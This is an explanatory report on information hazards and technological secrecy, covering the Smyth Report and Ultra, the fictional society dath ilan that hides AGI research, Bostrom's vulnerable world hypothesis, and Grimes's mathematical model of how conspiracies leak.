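# Whether a society could hide its technological path, and how dangerous technical knowledge is controlled

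## What makes technical knowledge dangerous, and what hiding it means

Some true information makes it easier to do serious harm, so governments, scientific journals, laboratories and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) limit who may have it. This report covers how those limits work and whether a whole society could go further and conceal where its technology is heading. The only societies that try to do this are fictional, such as the world of dath ilan, but the extreme case is a good test of what secrecy can do.

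### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that true information will spread and cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The research group Convergence Analysis pointed out in *What are information hazards?* (2020) that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology creates a hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard rather than suppress the information, because the benefits of knowing it are so much larger.

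Three entries in Bostrom's long typology matter most for technology. One is the data hazard, which comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth faced this hazard in 1945 while drafting the official history of the American atomic bomb. He left out nearly all the numerical constants, partly because including them might have forced a complete revision before publication.

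An idea hazard does not require such detail. The idea alone that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, who can work out the rest.

An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public. People who want to do harm have countless methods to choose from, and anyone who singles out the effective ones does part of their search for them. The better defence researchers identify a country's worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's harmless example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

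People disagree about what "infohazard", the short form of "information hazard", should mean. Some writers, many of them on the discussion forum LessWrong, would reserve it for information that harms the person who learns it. A spoiler for a novel is a mild example. They argue that information that helps its holder and endangers everyone else is what people have always called a secret. Convergence Analysis considers the narrow usage a mistake, since Bostrom's definition treats harm to the knower as one subset among several. LessWrong's own reference page, *Information Hazards*, has an example of each kind. The broad sense is the useful one for technology, because most of the people at risk don't hold the knowledge.

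### Four things to hide

Someone who wants to hide a technology may be hiding any of four things: that it is possible, that someone is working on it, how it is done, or the data or object itself. They can lose the first two secrets and still keep much of the rest, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in August 1945.

The explosion over Hiroshima gave away the first, and President Truman gave away the second sixteen hours later in the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945). He named the weapon, said it was more powerful than 20,000 tons of TNT, and disclosed that the project had cost two billion dollars and that over 65,000 people were running its plants. He said the government would normally make public everything about its work on atomic energy, but for now it would not reveal the technical processes of production or all the military applications.

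Six days after Hiroshima, the government released Smyth's history, now called the Smyth Report. It described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and what the Nuclear Museum calls the basic physical processes behind the weapon, fission and the chain reaction. In *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) used Smyth's letters to trace what was cut from the drafts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and his advisers removed the metallurgy, much of the chemistry and all the work on ordnance, meaning the design of the bomb itself. The published text never mentions implosion, the method of the Nagasaki bomb, and it has only two paragraphs on Hanford, which used a fifth of the project's resources.

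According to Smyth, Groves wanted to cut the metallurgy and chemistry but keep the basic physics, because an average scientist could hardly do the metallurgy and chemistry without supplies and materials that were not available. Smyth admitted that he was not clear how to apply this test, but it makes some sense to withhold what outsiders would struggle to reproduce and not waste effort hiding what they could work out anyway. Groves also asked for more names in the text because he feared that scientists who felt slighted would give away secrets while claiming credit after the war.

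Writers still disagree about whether the Smyth Report misled its readers. Elyse Graham argued in the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* that it did, and brilliantly. She said the physics was relatively simple and the hard part was the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy, but Smyth's readers came away believing the reverse. Frank von Hippel replied in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that the purpose was to publish whatever science security allowed. The letters support von Hippel on motive, since they show officials cutting material for security. But Graham is right about the effect, and for years chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters about having been left out.

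The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, thought the first of the four mattered most. He wrote that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to finding it. The only secret the United States might have kept was therefore that the bomb was possible, and it had given that away without hesitation. Wiener expected that competent scientists anywhere in the world would need only a few years to work out the rest.

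The Soviet Union did take only four years, but that is weak evidence for Wiener, because Soviet scientists had much more information than the news from Hiroshima. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design in June 1945. Something can also be known to be possible in theory but not in practice. Truman himself said that scientists before 1939 already accepted that atomic energy could in theory be released. They lacked a practical method, and Hiroshima proved that one existed and that a large state could afford it.

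### Deep and shallow secrets

A secret is shallow if outsiders know that it exists but not what it contains, and deep if they do not even suspect that it exists. Deep secrets are harder to uncover because outsiders do not know to look for them. The legal scholar David Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), took this distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had drawn it in 1988 for disputes between private parties. For example, an employee who hears that her boss held a closed meeting about her work can ask what happened there, but she cannot ask about a meeting she does not know took place.

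Pozen treats the depth of a state secret as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. The sort of people matters because intelligence officers from a single agency tend to share a background and a habit of silence, while a few government lawyers told of the same plan may object to it and take their objections elsewhere.

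The same secret can also be deep for some people and shallow for others. The American public knew nothing of the atomic bomb, and the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes its astonishment at learning that an organisation of about 130,000 people had been working on one. Truman said that few of the workers in the plants knew what they were making, though they could see great quantities of material going in and nothing coming out. For them the secret was shallow, because they knew there was one. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, Soviet intelligence had known of Western research on the bomb since September 1941, almost four years before the American public did, even though the Soviet Union was the country from which Washington would soon most want to keep the secret.

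How deep a secret is also depends on how it is described. Pozen notes that everybody assumed a country at war was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was developing a nuclear one. Similarly, a society could not hide from its members that it does research, and at most it could hope to keep the direction of some of that research a deep secret.

Restrictions can make a secret shallower. A published rule that forbids work on a subject reveals that the subject exists and that somebody thinks it important. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest in it. Pozen counts published rules of secrecy as a gain for democracy because they give citizens a way to contest what officials do, but publishing the rules is a drawback for anyone trying to hide a technology.

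### Tacit knowledge and dual use

Even a complete leak may not give people the ability to use what was leaked. Physics Today quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy, and tacit knowledge as what nobody has expressed that way and perhaps nobody can. The usual example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain, and which no one teaches a child with a list of instructions.

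MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb design depends on skill of this kind. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had expected the design work to be easy once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought its task was too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. Soviet designers had Fuchs's description and Stalin's full backing, but they took slightly longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy it, with help from scientists who had worked on the original, and was slower than the Manhattan Project too.

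The need for tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays. The Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge took a massive effort. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Aaron Dennis lists what a state would need for a bomb, including fissile material, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. The need to acquire skills slowed both countries but did not stop either of them.

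MacKenzie and Spinardi argued from the same evidence that if tacit knowledge is held by people, it can be lost when they die, so a world that stopped designing nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented them. In 1995 they estimated that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling. They acknowledged, however, that people willing to take short cuts could still build a crude device reasonably quickly. Nick Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) makes the erosion of tacit knowledge part of a framework for disarmament that would be hard to reverse.

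Dual use, unlike tacit knowledge, makes hiding harder. Dual-use knowledge serves both beneficial and harmful ends, so whoever restricts it gives up some of the benefit. In his statement on Hiroshima, Truman already suggested that atomic energy might one day supplement coal, oil and falling water. The two uses are closer in biology, where methods that produce treatments can also help someone make a pathogen worse. It is also hard to say where a dangerous subject begins. Bostrom notes that a maker of biological weapons would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry, and that the work leading to the atomic bomb began in basic quantum and particle physics. A society that wanted to hide that work from the start would have had to hide a good deal of ordinary science.

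### How secrets come out, and where control can apply

Technical secrets get out in three ways: insiders leak them, on purpose or by accident; outsiders infer them from traces of the secret work; or others make the same discovery independently. Pozen observes that a larger circle of insiders raises the risk of the first two, because more people might talk and outsiders can glean information from more communications. The size of the circle does not affect independent rediscovery. Wiener wrote that a law of nature is the last thing in the world suited to secrecy, since anyone can investigate nature directly. He had seen a small example during the war, when three unrelated military projects, closed off from one another, each had to solve the same integral equation.

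The three routes usually work together over time. Gradual disclosure is the exposure of a secret bit by bit, through leaks, inferences and rediscoveries. The public learned of the atomic bomb all at once, when it was dropped on Hiroshima, but the Soviet government had been learning about it in pieces for years.

Those who want to prevent disclosure can act at several points, the earliest of which is funding. Bostrom argues that a country already far ahead of its rival may do better to fund less weapons research. Suppose it cannot keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its rival's level. Faster research then does not lengthen its lead and only hurries both countries towards more destructive weapons. The argument depends on more secrets leaking as the gap widens, which Bostrom offers as a possibility and does not try to demonstrate. It also fails if the rival would soon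 have developed the same weapons anyway.

The next point of control is the work itself. A laboratory can decline an experiment, and a whole field can give up a line of research, as the computer scientist Bill Joy urged in 2000 for parts of AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology. Declining research, like refusing to fund it, means deciding before anyone knows what it would have found. Control at publication comes later, when there is a result to judge, but by then the authors and their colleagues already know it. Groves relied on this kind of control when he cut Smyth's drafts and warned in the foreword that unauthorised disclosure would bring severe penalties under the Espionage Act. American law has since added a "born secret" rule, which restricts certain nuclear information from the moment it exists.

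After publication, a society can still try to control the stored data and the tools. Restrictions on a database work only while no free copy exists, and Bostrom pointed out in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already in the public domain. But what someone can do with a public genome depends on equipment, and he was more worried by the steady spread of machines that synthesise DNA. A supplier can still refuse a customer even when the sequence can no longer be withdrawn.

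## A society designed to hide its technological path

The most detailed design for a society that applies all these controls at once comes from fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, invented a parallel Earth named dath ilan for a 2014 April Fool's Day post, in which he claimed to be an average man from there. He has since rebuilt the world in a series of long online stories. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Dath Ilan* describes the later version, whose premise is that the median inhabitant is Yudkowsky. This world has a billion people, with an average IQ of 143 on Earth's scale, and a single world government called Governance. The Keepers, a group trained much more rigorously in reasoning, act as a counterweight to Governance and look after dangerous ideas.

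Dath ilan hides artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task. Its leaders fear that someone will build AGI before anyone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system do what people intend.

### The parts of the design

One story goes back a few generations to the day the policy began. The highest Keeper meets nine senior legislators in secret, and together they call the 324 Representatives to an emergency closed assembly. She tells the Representatives that the universe has turned out to be more dangerous than people had hoped. She wants to slow or halt several major technologies and allow much more electronic surveillance than anyone had ever considered. She also wants about a fifth of the world's ablest people, in this and later generations, to pretend to burn out or retire and then work on a secret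 project.

The Keeper does not give the Representatives her full reasons. She could in principle, but nothing is yet in place to stop the information from spreading, so telling 324 people would add a noticeable risk. Withholding the reasons guards against leaks, but it means the Representatives must decide on trust. She persuades them by killing herself and destroying her own brain, in a world that freezes almost all its dead in the hope of reviving them. The narrator explains that a sensible assembly ought to ignore such an act, because rewarding it would select for leaders willing to die. One reader objected that the Representatives go along with her anyway.

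The hidden project also guards against leaks by keeping the people who know the secret in one place. If "the ablest" means the top one per cent of a billion people, a fifth of them is two million, about fifteen times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. The project would also have to keep its secret for generations, compared with three years for the Manhattan Project. The pretence of burning out is meant to prevent inference, since outsiders might otherwise wonder where so many talented people had gone.

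Slowing down computing mainly guards against independent rediscovery, since people without powerful computers are less likely to stumble on AGI by experiment. The surveillance is meant to enforce the halt. In the 2014 post, the narrator recalls that computing stalled about ten years before he left, and he is fairly sure dath ilan could have built faster chips if its leaders had wanted them.

Dath ilan has also cut itself off from its past by hiding all its old books and mothballing its old cities. Ordinary citizens do not know why. Some readers think the purpose is to hide the early development of AI, which would make this another defence against inference. Anyone who could plot the speed of computers over the past century would see that they had stopped getting faster and wonder who had stopped the progress.

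The Keepers deal with the discoveries that happen anyway. *Dath Ilan* (Yudkowsky and Ravid, 2024), an earlier version of the reference page, mentions dath ilan's equivalent of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction on Earth. She took her idea for nuclear weapons to the Keepers first and told Governance only later. A discoverer who has someone trustworthy to tell about a dangerous idea is less likely to publish it. Because dath ilan has only one government, no foreign state can send spies or run a rival programme.

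Some of the theory behind AI is public in this society. The narrator of the 2014 post remembers surprising publicity for the theory of how a rational agent should make decisions, including agents that can modify themselves. He concludes that the authorities wanted as many people as possible to check the theory their AI developers were relying on. The Smyth Report similarly published the physics of the bomb and left out the ordnance. But publicizing the theory also leaves the public well prepared to rediscover the rest, so the design depends on nobody mentioning the possibility of AGI. Answering readers' questions in character, Yudkowsky said that his general education let him make many correct inferences about AGI as soon as anyone mentioned the possibility.

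Everyone in dath ilan knows that the Keepers withhold dangerous ideas, so the Keepers' secrets are shallow. The danger of AGI and the project to deal with it are a deep secret, because most people do not suspect that either exists. The shallow secrets help protect the deep one, because a citizen who notices a gap in public knowledge already has an explanation for it and has learned from childhood not to pry. But because everyone knows the Keepers have secrets, a determined citizen also knows to watch them.

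### What readers objected to

Several readers thought the Keepers would give themselves away by betting. Dath ilan guides much of its policy by prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. The Keepers may trade in some of them. Keltham, the hero of the serial *Project Lawful*, recalls that they bid against a plan to teach average children more computer science, explaining only that people would later vote it a bad idea. He also knows of a market that puts the chance of reviving the frozen dead at 97 per cent. He thinks this is absurdly high for a forecast about the distant future, and infers that the Keepers must have an ability nobody else knows about.

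One reader concluded that if the Keepers bet well on secret information, the secrets will leak through the prices. If the other traders lack the relevant facts, the price only shows the Keepers' stated position. Others replied that the Keepers could run a private market among themselves, or that stopping a dangerous policy matters more than avoiding a hint. On this second view, the Keepers' reputation exists so that people will read an unexplained bid from them as "don't do this, and don't ask why". That may protect the content of the secret, but it makes the secret shallower, because everyone can infer from a bid against teaching computer science that the danger has something to do with computers.

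Markets on Earth have the same problem. Just before the secret American operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, someone bet about $32,000 on the right outcome and won more than $400,000. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* describes a milder case on the betting site Manifold. A trader had signed an unreleased statement about AI and heard when it would appear. The trader stayed up refreshing the page and bet as soon as the statement was public, though nothing about the market required waiting until then.

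Silence about a technology can also be a clue that a society is hiding it. The narrator of the 2014 post says that nobody in dath ilan talked about nanotechnology, engineered viruses or advanced machine intelligence, although its serious thinkers must have imagined them. The silence seems conspicuous to him only in retrospect, after coming to a planet where people discuss all three. Someone who had never left would have had nothing to compare it with. One reader at first found the silence the least believable part of dath ilan, but came to think it possible because Earth also has important ideas that most people never hear of and only a few quietly discuss.

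In *dark ilan*, a work of fan fiction that is not part of Yudkowsky's own world, Brennan makes the case against hiding history. Its hero, Vellam, is a cheese inspector of average ability who works out the AGI secret by himself and goes to live in the hidden laboratory, where one person in ten arrived the same way. He notices that the official reason for hiding history makes no sense, because dath ilan has self-driving cars and computer vision, which hint much more strongly that a thinking machine is possible than anything about the invention of fire. A Keeper answers that the real danger is people learning how fast computers can improve. Vellam replies that hiding a century or two would then be enough, and that the faster computers developed, the less history there would be to hide. Since more history than that is hidden, he correctly concludes that there is a second secret.

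Keepers in Brennan's story swear never to lie, though they may mislead. This helps Vellam, who listens for a denial and notices that the Keeper doesn't give one. A society that needs to trust the people who guard its secrets can't easily let them flatly deny those secrets.

Another objection was that stopping progress would take the cooperation of every manufacturer, because whoever makes the fastest computers normally drives competitors out of business. One reader thought this could hardly be done subtly. Yudkowsky's general answer to such problems is that dath ilan's people are very able and good at coordinating. Some readers found this unsatisfying because he described the results of good coordination without saying how anyone had achieved it. Ability alone would not be enough. If everyone were cleverer, officials at a drug regulator might catch more errors in a company's application,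 but the company's staff would also be better at hiding them.

In a chat session published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky described dath ilan as a world coordinated enough to halt its computing industry and make powerful computers only in one hidden base. He does not offer it as a plan for Earth, which he said "was never going to go down that route". He did not expect even an AI company to keep an idea secret if 150 of its staff knew it, because some of them would chat about it with outsiders over a beer. A story can show how the parts of such a society would fit together, but it is not evidence that real people could run one.

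### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that a society might need measures this drastic. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

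Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a condition in which states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

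His main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. In it, Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He would want other physicists to stop publishing, but few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the knowledge he wanted to contain.

Suppose that he nevertheless persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. The ban would face legal and political challenges, and the government could not publicly defend it in detail. Physicists forced out of their field would wonder about the reason. Some would guess correctly, and a few of those would tell colleagues to impress them. An opponent of the ban might publish the secret on principle. Careless or disgruntled employees would leak information, and spies would carry the secret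 abroad. Even if it never leaked, scientists in other countries would discover it for themselves. Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap.

Dath ilan avoids some of these problems. The Keepers can resolve Szilard's dilemma because people trust them enough to stop when asked, even without an explanation. The hidden project employs many of the people who would otherwise try to guess what is being hidden, and there are no foreign governments. But these solutions depend on a world government and extraordinary public trust, and Bostrom assumes neither in his example.

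Bostrom does not expect secrecy to hold, so he looks at what could protect people after a secret is out. If more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which he finds plausible, there are over 8,000 of them among eight billion people. Harsh penalties would not deter them, so the police would have to catch every one before they acted. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than one per cent of world output.

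He also thinks such a system might have to exist before anybody knows what it is for. Building it would take years, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. A society could build the system and leave most of it switched off.

### Objections to the surveillance

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views and make everyone more guarded and conventional. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. He calls even a system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later switch it on. He suggests that the risk might be smaller if several independent parties had to agree before the system could operate, and if it showed officials only what they needed to see. He says little about how likely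 these safeguards are to work, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. If Hanson is right about the trend, a society that adopted total surveillance would be accepting its dangers for protection it may never need.

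The astronomer Milan Ćirković worries that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Even well-intentioned surveillance might therefore add to the residual, and fighting totalitarianism might reduce it.

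Bostrom's paper gives a reason to think that changes in the number of would-be destroyers matter less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. It might be one, or thousands. Suppose that threshold could lie anywhere across several factors of ten, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers moves it by only about 0.3 of a factor of ten, since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3. The risk then falls by about 10 per cent if the range covers three factors of ten, and by about 5 per cent if it covers six, which are the same figures Bostrom gives. Surveillance that doubled the number would raise the risk by only a similar amount. Ćirković illustrates his effect mainly with a novel, and the effect would have to be very strong to decide the matter.

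Ćirković's other proposal is to map the space of possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares the map to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car, which includes the parts likely to fail but not every bolt. A society could use such a map to avoid dangerous technologies, but the map would also be a severe attention hazard. The mapmakers would probably have to keep part of it secret, which would require something like the Keepers.

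### Consent to a secret nobody knows about

The High-tech Panopticon would be visible, since everybody would wear it. Bostrom expects that people would support it after a few cities were destroyed, but that the will to act might never appear without such evidence. If the danger is itself an information hazard, a government cannot fully describe it to the people whose support it needs, a problem the leaders of dath ilan avoid by not asking the public.

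The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a democracy can justify a secret only through an open process. Officials may hide the content of a policy, but citizens must be able to debate the decision to hide it. The philosopher Sissela Bok had proposed a similar test for official deception in *Lying* (1978), accepting only practices that people can debate openly and consent to in advance. Shallow secrets can pass these tests. For example, drivers don't need to know where unmarked police cars are to vote on whether the police may use them, and they can change their minds at the next election.

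A deep secret seems to fail automatically, because people cannot debate a decision they do not know was made. The best defence is that people can consent to a general rule. The citizens of dath ilan know that the Keepers hide dangerous ideas, and they could agree that some of these should be hidden so well that nobody suspects they exist. They would then have consented to deep secrets in general, though not to any particular one.

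This defence has some force, but its strength depends on what people thought they were agreeing to. Someone who lets the Keepers withhold a few harmful ideas has not obviously agreed to slower computers, pervasive surveillance, the loss of all recorded history and the removal of a fifth of the most able people from public life. These burdens fall on everybody, and the public cannot weigh them against a benefit it has never heard of. It also cannot withdraw its consent. Dath ilan holds a yearly festival to rehearse overthrowing the government, but this is a good safeguard only against abuses that people can see.

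The Representatives' vote helps only a little. They knew that a secret existed and what would be lost by keeping it, so for them the secret was shallow, and they could have refused. But they did not know the reasons for it, and their successors can reconsider the policy only if someone tells them about it.

Defenders could also appeal to hypothetical consent, arguing that people would agree to the secrecy if they knew the facts. But the people who keep the secret also decide what everyone else would say. In *Secrets* (1982), Bok accepted that states need some secrecy but warned that it shuts out the criticism that would correct bad judgement. Keltham sees the same problem from inside the story. He trusts the Keepers, but he notes that most of what they bid against does not get done, and that if they were corrupt they could be steering all of Civilization that way.

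Later disclosure would make the policy easier to defend. Dath ilan hides its old books instead of burning them, so once the danger has passed, its people could in principle open the archives and judge what their leaders did. But by then some of them would have lived their whole lives under the policy and might not believe the explanation. Yudkowsky's story *Lies Told to Children* has a small version of this problem. The adults of a village stage the persecution of red-haired people to test whether children will resist it, and when one boy does, they tell him the truth and pay him well. One reader asked how the boy could know that this explanation was not another lie.

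## How secrets escape through the people who hold them

The more people know a secret and the longer they have to keep it, the more likely it is that one of them gives it away. The Oxford researcher David Robert Grimes (2016) tried to quantify this risk in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings, by estimating how long so many people could have kept quiet. The same calculation applies to a society trying to hide a technology.

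### The leak model

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance p of giving it away in any one year, whatever the others do. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, so all N keep quiet for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). When p is small this is almost exactly exp(−pNt), and the chance that the secret is out by time t is therefore

L(t) ≈ 1 − exp(−pNt).

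Grimes uses a slightly different formula. He calculates the chance of at least one leak in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and uses it as the yearly rate of a Poisson process, the standard model for rare, independent events. His formula and the simple one agree when pN is small, but they differ for very large groups because Grimes's rate can never exceed one leak a year. In his results, a plot by 714,000 people takes about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure, compared with about one year under the simple formula.

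To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) program of mass surveillance of internet users, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment from them. In the third, the FBI ignored years of warnings from one of its own scientists, Frederic Whitehurst, that its forensic methods were unsound. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke, and solved for p.

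| Scandal | People involved, at most | Years hidden | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Nobody knows how many people knew each secret, so Grimes used the size of the whole organisation or department, which makes p as low as possible. He then based his predictions on the lowest of the three estimates, to give the conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret.

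At that rate, 10,000 holders produce 0.041 leaks a year, or about one every 24 years, and the secret has an even chance of lasting ln 2 / 0.041 ≈ 17 years. To keep the risk of a leak below 5 per cent for a century, 100pN must stay under −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which limits the number of holders to about 125. With the FBI estimate of p, that limit falls to two. A hidden project of two million people, like dath ilan's, would have an even chance of lasting one month at the original rate.

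### The error and the correction

These figures assume that N stays the same. Grimes also wanted to cover one-off secrets, such as a staged event, whose holders need no successors when they die. N then falls over time, and so does the expected rate of leaks. But the original paper put the current rate into the formula for a constant rate, as if the group had always been its current size. In one example, 5,000 people share a secret, p is 5 in a million, and the group halves every ten years. The formula gave a chance of exposure that rose to 12 per cent after 14 years and then declined.

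The chance that the secret has come out at any time so far cannot decline. A reader pointed this out on the journal's website three days after publication. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) compared the falling curves to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life if you wait long enough.

Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the faulty equation that March with one that adds up the leak rate over the whole period:

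L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds).

Every curve now rises or levels off. In the example, the chance of exposure is about 20 per cent after 14 years and settles near 30 per cent. The results for groups of constant size, on which the paper's conclusions are based, did not change.

The science writer Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thought that the corrected model had little value because it is a standard probability curve with improbable numbers in it. He is right that the mathematics is elementary, but the corrected model does show that when pN is small, the risk depends only on p and on the total number of person-years for which people hold the secret. At Grimes's lowest p, the risk reaches 5 per cent after about 12,500 person-years, which is a century for a group of 125 and fifteen months for a group of 10,000.

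Deaths therefore help keep a secret only if nobody has to replace the dead. A society that hides a technology for generations must keep briefing new people, and the number who know may grow. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) estimated that if the pandemic had been a hoax known only to the staff of public health bodies, about 53,000 people, they would have had an even chance of hiding it for 171 weeks. If the fast-growing number of researchers publishing on the disease had also known, that would have fallen to 50 weeks.

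### How far to trust the estimates

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) objects that the data can include only exposed conspiracies. We can't count the secrets that people are still keeping, so we don't know what share of all secrets comes out. Grimes conceded that this might bias his estimates upwards, but thought his cautious choices elsewhere made up for it. The bias could be large. If only one in ten secrets of PRISM's size came out within six years, the true p would be roughly a seventh of his estimate.

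The headcounts push the other way. If 300 people at the NSA understood PRISM, and not all 30,000, then p is a hundred times higher than Grimes supposed. This error would partly cancel out if he applied the model only to similar organisations and again counted all their staff. But the share of staff who know varies enormously. Grimes assumed that all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have known of a faked moon landing, whereas Hagen sees no reason why it would have taken more than a few hundred. With 300, the model gives the hoaxers a 93 per cent chance of lasting from 1969 to the present. (There are better arguments against the hoax. Soviet astronomers tracked the flight and would have loved to expose it.)

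Hagen also disputes the figure of 25 years for Tuskegee. Grimes counted from 1947, when he considered that the study had become unethical because penicillin could cure the men. But doctors had been deceiving them since 1932, and the model depends on how long people kept the secret. Using 40 years lowers p to about 2.6 in a million, a modest change compared with the other uncertainties.

The model also assumes that p stays the same from year to year. Even if it did for any one group, outsiders would not know how discreet that group was. Suppose a group of 500 people is equally likely to be as discreet as the NSA's staff or as leaky as the FBI's. At first, the average risk of a leak is about 6 per cent a year. If the group goes 20 years without one, it is probably the discreet kind, and the risk for the next year is nearer 1 per cent. A secret that has already lasted for years is therefore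 less likely to leak in the next year than a new one held by the same number of people, unless something changes.

### Ultra

The best-known large secret that lasted is Ultra, the British name for intelligence from deciphered enemy messages, above all German ones enciphered on the Enigma machine. Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, had nearly 10,000 staff in 1945, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*. The British public did not learn what they had done until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*. John P. Campbell notes in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that Winterbotham had himself administered the oath of lifelong secrecy to wartime recruits.

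Thousands of people kept the Ultra secret for 29 years, and the case is often cited as proof that so many people can keep a secret. At Grimes's lowest p, 10,000 people would have about a 30 per cent chance of doing so, which makes their success unsurprising. If 30,000 people knew, the chance falls to 3 per cent. The FBI estimate fits the case much less well, since it implies about 70 leaks from 10,000 people over the same period.

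Besides relying on veterans to keep quiet, the government controlled what was published about Ultra. According to *Policing the Past*, by the historian Richard Aldrich (2004), the Joint Intelligence Committee decided in July 1945 that the existence of this intelligence should "NEVER be disclosed". Officials doubted that they could keep the secret for long, because anyone who compared British and German records would wonder how Allied commanders had reacted so fast. They therefore screened the memoirs of ministers and generals and had official historians sign an undertaking to hide Ultra in their books, which Aldrich calls the last deception operation of the war.

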